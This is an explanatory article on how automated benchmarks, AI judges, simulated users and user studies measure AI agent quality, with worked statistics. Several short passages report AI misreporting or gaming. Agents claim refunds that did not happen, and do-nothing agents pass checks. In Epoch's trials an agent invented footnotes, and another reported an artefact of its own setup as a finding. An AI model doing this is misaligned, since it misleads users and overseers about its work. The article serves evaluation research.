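# User studies and automated benchmarks as measures of AI agent quality

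## What automated benchmarks and user studies measure

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, by using software tools or holding a conversation. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and search the web, and anyone who builds or buys one needs to know how well it works. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a computer runs and scores without human participants. In a user study, people use the system, and researchers record their results, behaviour or opinions.

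Most published evaluation is automated. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and most agents. It found that 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match with a stored solution, 17.1% had another language model do some of the grading, and 13.0% used human ratings. Critics argue that a score obtained without users is poor evidence of what happens when people use the system. Defenders reply that user studies are small, slow and costly, and that users are unreliable judges. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the word "quality" for several different things.

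### One order, four evaluations

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, includes a shopper named Mei Davis who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she cannot have both. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The agent should process the return of the bottle, refund her credit card, and include the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its reply.

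A rule-based check is a program that marks a task as passed or failed. Here it compares the shop's database after the conversation with the expected database, then searches the agent's messages for the two figures. It doesn't check how the agent reached the result, so an agent that issued the return without asking Mei to confirm it would break the shop's policy but could still pass, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't detect rudeness either, because rudeness doesn't change the database. An agent can even pass by doing nothing when the correct response is a refusal. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a customer who asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, where the database should stay the same. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the benchmark's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks.

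An AI judge is a language model that grades another system's output or conversation. It can rate politeness, clarity or respect for the shop's policy, which the database check doesn't measure. But it can use only the material the evaluator supplies. If that is only the transcript, the judge cannot tell whether a refund went through or the agent just said it did. Its rating of Mei's satisfaction is also a guess, because nobody asked her.

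A simulated user is a language model instructed to play the customer. It writes Mei's side of the conversation, mainly so that the check or the judge has something to grade. Its instructions include her mood, "in debt and sad today, but very brief". Researchers can run the same task hundreds of times with different wording each time. The result shows how well the agent handles the customer as that model plays her, but not whether people with a real bottle to return write like that or lose patience at the same point.

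A participant is a person who uses the system as part of a user study. If a participant takes Mei's place, the researchers can record what a real person says to the agent, how long the conversation takes, when the person gives up, if they do, and what they think of it afterwards. But the customer in this benchmark never sees the exchanges between the agent and the shop's database, so if the agent reports a refund and has in fact returned the wrong item, the participant may well leave satisfied. A participant playing Mei also has none of their own money at stake.

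### The parts of quality

At least seven separate things go under the name of quality, and no single method covers them all.

| Part of quality | In Mei Davis's case | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | The database shows the right return | Rule-based check or expert review |
| The user's own result | She gets the larger saving and knows both amounts | Correct answers, sound decisions, money or time saved |
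| Effort | The messages and minutes it cost her | Conversation logs, timing |
| Satisfaction | Whether she liked the experience | Questionnaire |
| Trust | Whether she believes the refund will arrive | Questionnaire, or whether people act on the agent's advice |
| Willingness to use it again | Whether she would choose the agent over a phone call next time | Questionnaire, or actual return visits |
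| Lasting effects | Whether months of such help change her habits or mood | Repeated measurement over weeks |

Task success and the user's result are similar but can differ. An agent may process the return perfectly while Mei misreads the reply and thinks the exchange also went through. High trust is good only if the agent deserves it.

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Lee, Srivastava and colleagues found that users' ratings of a model's help can conflict with how well they do when using it. They gave 350 paid online workers crossword puzzles to solve with help from a chatbot, which ran on one of four language models. Workers rated TextDavinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, as the most helpful on all five puzzles. But its users got significantly more letters right on only one puzzle, and did significantly worse on another. Lee and colleagues suspect that workers found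 fluent, confident answers helpful even when they were wrong. Current models make far fewer such mistakes, which should narrow the gap between ratings and accuracy, though helpfulness ratings still don't measure how many letters users get right.

The same paper classifies evaluations by whether they assess the final output or the whole process, whether they use the perspective of the user or of a third party, and whether they measure quality, such as accuracy, or preference, such as enjoyment. An ordinary benchmark covers only one of the eight possible combinations, a third party's assessment of the quality of the final output.

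### Participants and outside readers

The phrase "human evaluation" often refers to grading by people who never used the system and only read its transcripts or outputs. Their grades can differ considerably from those of people who did use it, and Lee and colleagues measured the difference in a news summarization task. Thirty-nine workers corrected summaries written by several models. TextDavinci's summaries needed the least editing, about 12 word changes each against 16 for a smaller model, TextBabbage, and the workers rated TextDavinci's help at 4.2 out of 5 against 3.4. Eighteen outside readers then judged a sample of the original summaries and found 89% of TextBabbage's consistent with the article, but only 65% of TextDavinci's. Both groups may be right, since the workers rated how much the model helped them and the readers rated the text itself. TextBabbage had copied long stretches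 of the articles, which keeps a summary accurate but perhaps makes it a poor draft to work from.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found the same divide with chatbots. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes its pilot evaluation of seven applications from five organisations. In the example results that NIST (2025) published, scores run from 0 to 10, and higher means riskier. Annotators who read people's conversations with a meal-planning chatbot gave it 3.56, while the people who had used it gave it 2.03. A chatbot that was supposed to discuss television series without spoilers got 3.58 from annotators and 5.00 from users. The two groups answered different questions, so the gaps are not a pure measure of bias. They also point in opposite directions, so no fixed correction would turn annotators' scores into users'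 scores.

### Validity and reliability

A measurement is valid if it captures the quality it is meant to capture, and reliable if repeating it gives the same result. The do-nothing airline agent's 38% score is reliable because it is the same every time the test is repeated, but it is worthless as a measure of customer service. A customer's star rating is more valid because it bears directly on satisfaction, but it is less reliable, since the same customer might give three stars on Monday and four on Thursday.

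Psychologists can't observe personality traits directly, so they had to consider early on whether a test measures the abstract quality it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces this idea, called construct validity, to work by Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. The paper treats contamination (test questions that leak into a model's training data) and annotators' errors as problems of reliability, and suggests that many separate measurements can offset them. This seems to understate the problem of contamination. Averaging reduces random noise, but leaked questions push scores upward, so the average is inflated too.

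Bean and colleagues break validity down further. Content validity is whether the tasks cover every important aspect of the quality, ecological validity is whether they resemble real settings, and predictive validity is whether scores predict later performance. Of the benchmark papers they reviewed, 53.4% gave evidence of validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so benchmarks don't fully deserve their reputation for rigour, even for reliability.

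### The case for involving people

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, observe that evaluations cluster at two extremes, with either a chatbot answering set questions or an agent working unsupervised. Much real use falls in between. For example, a data analyst may let an agent write and run code, and step in only when a chart looks wrong. Testing the agent without the analyst can make it look worse than it is. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple feedback raised the score of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, from 0% to over 86% on hard programming problems. Starting from zero left unusual room to improve, so the figure doesn't indicate the typical gain. It does show that benchmarks can understate an agent's ability, although they are usually criticized for overstating it. The paper calls studies with people "costly and tricky", because accuracy then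 depends on the user's skill as well as the agent. Studies with experts and with beginners could therefore correctly report different scores for the same agent.

Lee and colleagues asked whether developers who pick the model with the best standalone score also pick the one people do best with. Across 1,015 recorded interactions in five tasks, they found that this was not always the case. The rankings reversed in a minority of cases, which is a reason to check benchmark rankings with people rather than discard them.

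*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) criticizes how most tests handle harms such as manipulation and unhealthy dependence. They examine single replies, assume one standard user, and measure what a model produces instead of how it affects people. The replies in a long conversation may each look harmless but do damage together. Even when a classifier flags a sentence as manipulative, researchers have to measure its effect on readers to know whether it changed a decision. This last objection is the hardest to answer because it holds however good the model or the classifier becomes.

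Ibrahim and colleagues argue that once an experiment with participants has linked a model behaviour to an effect on users, a cheap automated test for that behaviour can replace the experiment. They also note that a study in which people grade single replies does not show how a conversation develops, while an automated simulation over many turns can capture some of this.

The defence of benchmarks starts from the difficulty of human evaluation. Yao and colleagues point out that judging a real service agent often requires end users to say whether the problem was solved and experts to say whether the agent followed the rules. They focused on writing tasks with a single right outcome, so that a database comparison could replace "subjective and noisy human judgments". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every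 objective but recommends them where time, expertise or resources are short. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026) reports that the accompanying draft guidance finds them best suited to structured, verifiable and stable tasks, and weaker where judgements are subjective or people are involved.

### Kinds of user study

In open-ended use, participants bring their own aims. NIST's pilot, for example, included "Free Play" sessions in which people asked a chatbot about any topic they liked. Their motives are real, but each person does a different task, and there is no answer key. In a role-play task, participants act out a need that the researchers wrote, as with Mei Davis. Everyone faces the same problem and the researchers know the right outcome, but the participants don't actually have the need.

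A randomized experiment assigns participants by chance to different systems, or to working with or without help. Any other differences between the groups are then due to chance, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in results to the system. Participants may do role-play tasks or their own work.

Ratings inside a live product come from people with real needs, and often from many of them. These ratings are subject to a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Customers who leave a rating may be angrier or happier than those who don't. Researchers can also study conversation logs without asking for a rating. Ibrahim and colleagues value logs for their scale and realism, but warn that companies rarely share them, that they raise privacy problems, and that they are weak evidence of cause and effect.

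### When a benchmark and a user study disagree

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play the customers in Yao and colleagues' benchmark. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

The check may be faulty and reject solutions that served the customer just as well. But the participants could not see the database, so some may have believed the agent when it claimed to have made a change that never happened. Both faults could be present, in different conversations.

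A little arithmetic shows why the disagreement cannot settle the matter. Suppose the check and the participants each give a yes-or-no verdict on the same question, and their verdicts differ in *d* conversations out of 100. In each of those, exactly one verdict is wrong. Let *b* be the number of conversations in which both are wrong. Then

errors by the check + errors by participants = *d* + 2*b*

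If the automated check and the participants disagree on 30 cases (*d* = 30) and are never both wrong on the same case (*b* = 0), the check could be flawless and the participants wrong 30 times, or the reverse, or each could be wrong 15 times. A larger study would estimate *d* more precisely but wouldn't show who made the errors. Agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are right either, because comparing them doesn't reveal *b*. And if the verdicts concern different parts of quality, there may be no error at all, since an agent can process a return correctly and still annoy the customer.

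Deciding which measure made which errors requires evidence of the outcome that doesn't depend on either verdict. For Mei's order, an auditor with the database, the shop's policy and the transcript could establish whether the right item was returned with her consent. For the crosswords, only the solution grid could show that some of the helpfulness was an illusion. A second AI judge may share the first one's faults, and another hundred participants still couldn't see the database. The auditor can make mistakes too, but other people can inspect them. Satisfaction is different because the customer's own report is what's in question, and the closest thing to an independent check is whether she comes back.

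## Automatic scores compared with human ratings, from early chatbots to current models

An automatic score can stand in for customers' reports of satisfaction only if it rises and falls with them. Researchers usually check this with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together in a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Published correlations between automatic scores and human ratings run from about zero to nearly 1. Much of that variation comes from who gave the ratings and how much the systems differed from each other.

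### Early dialogue systems

In 1997 Walker, Litman, Kamm and Abella published PARADISE, a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, such as automated telephone services. People use the system and rate their satisfaction, and researchers then find the weights that best predict those ratings from automatic measures of each conversation. One of the measures in PARADISE is task completion, according to *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016). Researchers can then use the weights to estimate satisfaction for conversations that nobody rated. But the weights come from a user study, and they may stop working when the system or its callers change.

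A telephone service has a task that callers either complete or don't. A chatbot built for open conversation has none, and collecting users' ratings on a large scale is expensive. In the 2010s developers of such chatbots borrowed scores from machine translation, above all BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues had introduced in 2002. BLEU compares a system's text with a reference text written by a person, and rewards shared words and phrases. In its usual form, with equal weights, the formula is

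BLEU-N = *b* × (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

Here Pₙ is the share of *n*-word sequences in the system's text that also occur in the reference, and *b* is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference. BLEU-4, the most common version, counts sequences of one to four words. The formula multiplies the shares, so the score is zero if any share is zero, unless the program adds a small constant to prevent this.

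In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give an example of a good reply that gets a BLEU score of 0. One friend asks what the other wants to do tonight, and the other suggests a film. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot answers, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" This reply scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. A muddled reply such as "Nah, I love that stuff, let's do something active" gets a BLEU-2 score of √(8/9 × 6/8), or about 0.82, because eight of its nine words and six of its eight word pairs occur in the reference.

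Word overlap makes more sense in translation, where the source sentence fixes the meaning and good translations tend to resemble each other. Even there, BLEU was designed for use with several references, and researchers usually calculate it over a whole collection of texts. Chatbot developers often had only one reference per reply.

### Word overlap and readers' judgements

Liu and colleagues tested BLEU and similar scores on casual conversations from Twitter and technical help conversations from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus. For each set, 25 volunteers from a computer science department read 20 conversations with five candidate replies each, and rated how reasonable every reply was from 1 to 5. Three of the replies came from automatic systems, one came from a person, and one was a random line from elsewhere in the data, so that quality would vary widely. The researchers excluded two volunteers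 whose ratings agreed poorly with the others'.

The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the volunteers' ratings, which compares only the order of the replies. ROUGE is a word-overlap score from research on summaries. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. The embedding score compares the average list for the reply with the average list for the reference.

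| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the volunteers against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On the Ubuntu conversations, no automatic score correlated significantly with human ratings. BLEU-4's correlation on Twitter is weak evidence because it comes from the small constants that prevent zero scores. Only four replies scored above one billionth. The volunteers agreed with each other enough to rule out noisy human judgement as the explanation for these results.

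The embedding scores were reliable but not valid. On the Ubuntu data, one chatbot design scored 0.580 and another scored 0.130, each with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) of only ±0.003. A developer could easily have mistaken this for firm evidence that the first design gave better replies.

The case against these scores has limits. Liu and colleagues used one reference per reply, and they cite earlier work in which a version of BLEU with several human-rated references correlated weakly to moderately with human judgments. They expect word overlap to work better in narrow tasks with few acceptable answers. They also compared single replies, while developers mostly compare averages over thousands. Averaging removes most random error but not systematic error. For example, BLEU-1, which counts single words, gave clearly lower scores to replies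 whose length differed from the reference by more than a few words, though the volunteers rated them about the same as other replies. Averaging would not correct the low scores of a chatbot whose replies were consistently shorter or longer than the references.

Most current benchmarks have moved away from scoring open conversation by word overlap. Most now use exact match for at least some answers, which is even stricter than word overlap but defensible where only one answer is right. For conversation, Liu and colleagues suggested training an evaluation model that takes the context into account, though they worried that building one might be as hard as building a good chatbot. Language models later became good enough both to hold conversations and to evaluate them, and AI judges are now the usual way to grade open-ended replies.

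### Participants' ratings and outside readers' ratings

The volunteers in that experiment rated replies in conversations they had not taken part in. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) tested how well such readers can stand in for participants. It started from 1,920 role-play conversations with four chatbots, in which participants acted out an emotional situation over six turns. Afterwards they rated the chatbot on politeness, empathy, likability, repetitiveness and making sense, and rated the conversation overall. In October 2023 the researchers paid online workers to rate the same conversations on the same scales, with three workers for each conversation. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge.

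For single conversations, the readers' ratings correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.32, and GPT-4's at 0.59. The readers also barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating. Raters who disagree that much among themselves can't agree closely with anyone else, so some of the gap between readers and participants must be noise. Careless work may have added to the noise, since the researchers rejected a quarter of the assignments.

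GPT-4 may have outperformed the readers because of its instructions rather than a better understanding of the participants. Svikhnushina and Pu took those instructions from their earlier project, which aimed to approximate participants' ratings. Readers prepared as carefully might also have come closer to the ratings.

When scores were averaged over many conversations, the ordinary correlation between readers' and participants' ratings was 0.97, but the rank correlation was only 0.61, which is not significantly different from zero with so few averages. The readers' ratings set only one chatbot significantly apart from the rest. Such an outlier can produce a high ordinary correlation even when the remaining scores are in the wrong order, so the readers' ratings would have been little help in choosing among the three similar chatbots. GPT-4's average ratings again matched the participants'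 more closely than the readers' did, with an ordinary correlation of 0.99 and a rank correlation of 0.83.

Participants' ratings differed between happy and unhappy situations, and the size of the difference depended on the chatbot. The readers' ratings showed neither effect, so a developer relying on them wouldn't have known that any of the chatbots handled the two kinds of situation differently.

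Some automatic evaluations replace the participant as well as the rater. In self-play, an early relative of the simulated user, a chatbot converses with itself and a program scores the result. Sanders, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Proper Evaluation of Automated Conversational Systems*, checked one such evaluation with people. Their chatbot asked for charitable donations. One version planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each of two possible replies and choosing the reply with the better predicted outcome. In self-play, this version's conversations had a more positive tone and showed more intent to donate.

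Thirty students then talked to the chatbot, 15 to each version. Those who had the planning version found it friendlier, consistent with the self-play results, but they were less willing to use it again. Their answers about donating did not differ significantly from the other group's. The planning took 5 to 10 seconds per reply, and the students rated its speed lower. The self-play scores covered tone and intent to donate but not the wait, which may have put the students off. Some also complained of repetition, vague answers and pressure to donate, though students in the other group made similar complaints.

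The evidence from Sanders and colleagues is weak. They excluded one outlier from each group, leaving 14 students in each, and tested 19 questions. At the 5% level, 19 tests produce about one false positive on average even if the two chatbots are identical. The result on willingness to use the chatbot again (*p* = 0.015) could be a false positive.

### Benchmarks and preferences for four Llama models

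The best case for using automated benchmarks to predict human opinion comes from *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025). The study tested four chatbots from Meta's Llama 2 family, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It had 2,104 paid annotators compare each chatbot's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and rate their preference from 1 to 7, with at least three annotators judging each comparison. The comparisons covered 11,291 single prompts, such as a request for a minestrone recipe, and 2,081 longer conversations.

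The researchers also ran the four models on 160 benchmarks, covering school and university subjects, common sense, reading and programming. They calculated the correlation between each benchmark and each of 55 sets of human ratings. Most were strongly positive.

Five areas were exceptions. Across the four models, human ratings for adversarial dishonesty, adversarial harmfulness and safety mostly fell as benchmark scores rose. Ratings for language assistance and open question answering had no correlation with most benchmarks, which surprised the researchers because some of the benchmarks consist of open questions. For the three safety-related areas, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break the rules more easily, or that the safety tests may be poor.

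The annotators were outside readers who, even for the longer conversations, compared transcripts of other people's chats. The paper's abstract presents the results as a way to anticipate "real-world user satisfaction", but no users were asked whether they were satisfied. Readers ordered similar chatbots poorly in Svikhnushina and Pu's experiment, so separate evidence is needed that readers' preferences predict users' satisfaction.

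### How much four models can show

Each correlation is calculated from only four points, one per model. If two measures are unrelated and follow bell-shaped distributions, a sample of four is equally likely to produce any correlation between −1 and 1. So 5% of unrelated benchmarks would reach 0.9 or more by chance. The standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to almost 1 for an observed correlation of 0.9 among four models.

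Having 160 benchmarks doesn't solve this, because all the scores come from the same four models. These models are similar in design and training and differ mainly in size. Larger models usually do better at almost everything, so any quantity that grows with size will tend to correlate with the ratings. The amount of memory each model takes up would probably correlate strongly too, even though it doesn't measure conversation quality. The negative correlations for safety are also based on four data points, so they warrant the same caution.

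Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three underlying dimensions account for the full table of 8,800 correlations, and they read these as signs of a general ability along with narrower ones, such as safety. But they tested only four models, and correlations across four models can never produce more than three dimensions. Each correlation uses the models' distances from the average of all four, and those distances always add up to zero, so the fourth follows from the other three. Almost any data from four models would therefore have given three dimensions.

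Their predictions have a similar problem. The researchers fitted a formula to three of the models, using about 150 benchmark scores as inputs, and predicted the human ratings of the fourth. The predictions were mostly close, but the fourth model came from the same family, so a formula that captured only the effect of model size could also do well on this test. The researchers warn that the small sample may limit how far the results apply to other models. Predicting ratings for models from other companies would be a harder test, and public preference votes and developers' ratings of coding agents provide data for it.

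The study is still evidence that benchmark scores have some relation to what people like. When Meta made a model ten times larger, its benchmark scores and readers' ratings both improved in most areas. By contrast, BLEU scores did not track human ratings of responses in technical conversations, even when some of those responses were random lines.

### Close competitors and range restriction

A benchmark that ranks very different models well, such as one with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, may fail to rank models that are close in quality. People choosing among the leading models usually face these smaller differences. Statisticians use the term "range restriction" for the weaker correlation between benchmark scores and human ratings when the models compared are similar.

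Suppose that human ratings have one part that follows the benchmark score in a straight line and another part that is unrelated to it. Call the total variance of the ratings (the square of their spread) 1, and let *r* be the correlation across all models. Then the benchmark accounts for *r*² of the variance and everything else for 1 − *r*². Now keep only a group of similar models, and let *u* be the spread of their benchmark scores divided by the full spread. The part that follows the benchmark shrinks to *r*²*u*², while the other part stays the same size. The correlation within the group is therefore

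*r′* = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.2, the top of the fraction is 0.18 and the bottom is √0.2224, so *r′* is about 0.38. The next table shows how quickly a correlation of 0.9 declines. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, its last column gives the chance that the model with the higher benchmark score also gets the higher human rating when two models are picked at random from the group, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

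| Spread of the group relative to all models (*u*) | Correlation within the group (*r′*) | Chance of ranking a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 76% |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 56% |

The formula assumes that the relation is linear and that the unrelated part varies equally at every level, which may not hold for the most advanced models. Besides noise, the unrelated part includes abilities that people care about but the benchmark omits, such as good judgement about what to leave out of a report. Among models with nearly equal scores, those abilities can matter more than the remaining difference on the benchmark. A benchmark with a correlation of 0.9 is therefore useful for ruling out weak models, but not for choosing between two that score nearly the same.

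### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, summarizes models' benchmark results in a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has also tested AI agents on its staff's own work because, according to *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), benchmarks have to run automatically and quickly, which limits them to "clean" tasks with a definite end. In the first trial, in February, agents failed all three tasks a researcher gave them. One agent copied the main text of an article to a publishing site but made up the footnotes.

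Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that a larger round followed in October, with six models and 11 tasks. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the score is the share of requirements met, using the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Even so, Epoch would have rejected or returned all of these tasks if a person had submitted them.

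One failure shows why Epoch wanted people to do the grading. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A program that checked for a finished experiment and a written conclusion would have passed the work, though someone who understood the experiment could see that the conclusion was wrong.

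In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the successors to the October leaders. None met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but when staff graded their work by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

Range restriction makes a gap like this unsurprising. Two models with almost the same index score may do equally well at real work, as the October leaders did, or differently, as their successors did. A model's index score can also change slightly. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164, while Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 166. That two-point change for one model is as large as the gap Lee reports between the two models.

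The 17-point difference is also uncertain. Suppose a round has 11 tasks, as October's did, and the difference between two models has an assumed standard deviation of 30 points across tasks. The standard error of the average difference would then be 30/√11, or about 9 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to 37. Fable 5.2 would still be the better choice for Epoch's work, but the two models could be tied.

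The choice of tasks also biases the scores. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on most first attempts. Dropping easy tasks keeps the test difficult but lowers the averages, so a score of 65% understates how much of Epoch's routine work the models can do.

Epoch's test is expert grading rather than a user study, because the staff judged finished work and did not use the agents for their own. Expert grading suits the question of whether Epoch could accept the output as it stands. Replacing the staff with an AI judge would be risky, since Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If staff used the agents as assistants, correction time would also matter. A report that meets 82% of the requirements but contains errors that are hard to spot may take longer to fix than one that meets 65% and has obvious gaps.

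## Exam questions answered by people with a chatbot's help

Exam questions allow a stricter comparison than opinion ratings because an answer key shows whether people reached the right answer, whatever they thought of the help. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested two chatbots alone, people alone, and people working with one of the chatbots on the same 396 questions. This gives an AI-alone score, which is how often the chatbot is right when given the full question directly, and a user-with-AI score, which is how often people are right when they use it.

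Chang and colleagues took their questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark with 57 subjects. After removing questions with errors, they chose 228 in elementary, high school and college mathematics, 84 in conceptual physics and 84 about moral scenarios. Lee and colleagues had earlier run a similar study with 30 MMLU questions.

### The experiment

Chang and colleagues preregistered the study, recording their main analyses before collecting the data. They recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person received $5 for about 25 minutes, plus 10 cents per correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned the subject and the chatbot, which ran on either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b.

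In the first phase, participants answered three questions on their own. In the second, they answered nine with the chatbot and had to send it at least one message per question. For these nine questions, some participants went straight to the chatbot (the direct-to-AI condition). Others had to answer each question alone first (the answer-first condition), so their answers to the same question could be compared before and after getting help. But people who have already tried a question may use a chatbot differently, so the direct-to-AI condition is probably closer to ordinary use.

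The website blocked copying and pasting, which made it harder to consult other tools and stopped people from pasting the exam text into the chatbot. Hidden use of other tools was probably rare, since when participants in a pilot switched from a wrong answer to a right one, the new answer matched the chatbot's in 63 of 66 cases.

### AI-alone and user-with-AI scores

The researchers measured the AI-alone score in two main formats. In the letter-only format, which leaderboards such as HELM use, the chatbot is given five solved examples and must reply with just A, B, C or D. In the free-text format, it is given the question and the options without further instructions and can reply in any form. GPT-4o then extracts the final answer. Each chatbot answered every question 50 times in each format. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

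| Chatbot and subject | People alone | AI alone, letter-only | AI alone, free text | People with AI, direct | People with AI, answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 | 90 |
| GPT-4o, high school maths | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 | 73 |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 | 78 |
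| Llama, elementary maths | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 | 90 |
| Llama, high school maths | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 | 64 |
| Llama, college maths | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 | 48 |
| Llama, physics | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 | 73 |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 | 74 |

On average, the letter-only score differed from the user-with-AI score by 21 percentage points, and the free-text score differed from it by 10. Letter-only scores were usually lower than the user-with-AI scores, so this common kind of benchmark usually underestimated how well people did with the chatbots.

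In mathematics and physics, GPT-4o's free-text scores were higher than the scores of people using it. In high school mathematics, people alone scored 41% and GPT-4o alone scored 85%. People who went straight to GPT-4o scored 70%, closing 29 points of the 44-point gap. In the other three subjects, they closed between about half and 70% of the gap.

Llama's free-text score was close to the user-with-AI score in mathematics but far below it on moral scenarios, where people did well without help. They scored 79% alone and 72% to 74% with the chatbot. The drop isn't statistically significant, but there is no sign that Llama helped.

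Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points in free text. The lead shrank to 9 points when people went directly to the chatbot and to 5 when they answered on their own before using it. The standard errors in the paper imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 3 to 15 points and 0 to 10 points, well below 25. Chance may explain a small part of the narrowing, since the people assigned Llama were about 3 points better on their own. A company choosing between an expensive model and one that can run on a phone could decide differently if the difference is 5 or 9 points rather than 25.

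Adding users changed the gap between the two models more than it changed their order. People with GPT-4o did better than people with Llama in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the tenth. But these two models were far apart, which makes them easy to rank. In a 100-person pilot, Chang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and they dropped GPT-4o-mini. A pilot of that size could easily have missed a moderate difference.

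### How much the answer format explains

Letting the chatbot answer in free text instead of a single letter removed about half the prediction error and needed no participants. This is the study's best argument for benchmarks. A chatbot helping a person normally writes out its calculations, which it cannot do if it must reply with one letter. Free text raised GPT-4o's score in high school mathematics from 49% to 85% and doubled Llama's score in elementary mathematics. It made almost no difference to GPT-4o's score in physics, where the questions test concepts.

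Comparing only the letter-only scores with the users' results would therefore have been misleading, because the error came largely from an unrealistic test rather than from the absence of people. Free-text scores weren't always closer to the users' results, though. For moral scenarios, GPT-4o's letter-only score was within 2 points of the users' results, while its free-text score was 6 or 7 points too low.

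Some of the remaining error may reflect the ban on pasting. Chang and colleagues point out that the free-text test in effect simulates a user who pastes in the whole question and accepts the reply. They blocked pasting to imitate people who have a question in their heads and no text to copy. A student with a worksheet can paste or photograph it, so the free-text score may be the better prediction for that student.

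### Predicting single questions

Averages can hide errors that cancel out, so the researchers also checked whether people with a chatbot's help did well on the same questions the chatbot did well on alone. Across questions, the chatbot's free-text scores correlated with user-with-AI scores at 0.45 in the direct condition and 0.46 in the answer-first condition.

Low correlations can come from noise, and each question had on average just under four answers per chatbot and condition. To account for this noise, Chang and colleagues simulated users whose chance of a right answer equalled the chatbot's own, with as many answers per question as in the real data. The simulated correlations ranged from 0.88 to 0.94. The real correlations are so much lower that the two scores can't be measuring the same thing.

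AI-alone scores and users' scores could still be more closely related than 0.45 suggests. Suppose a chatbot alone always solves 70% of the questions and never solves the other 30%, and that people using it have an 85% chance on the questions it can solve and a 45% chance on those it can't. Users' chances on each question could then be predicted exactly from the AI-alone score. But with four user answers per question, the correlation would be only about 0.67, because users' chances vary less from question to question and the noise matters more. The observed 0.45 is lower still, so AI-alone scores don't fully predict users' chances, but 0.67 may be a fairer standard than 0.9 for judging them.

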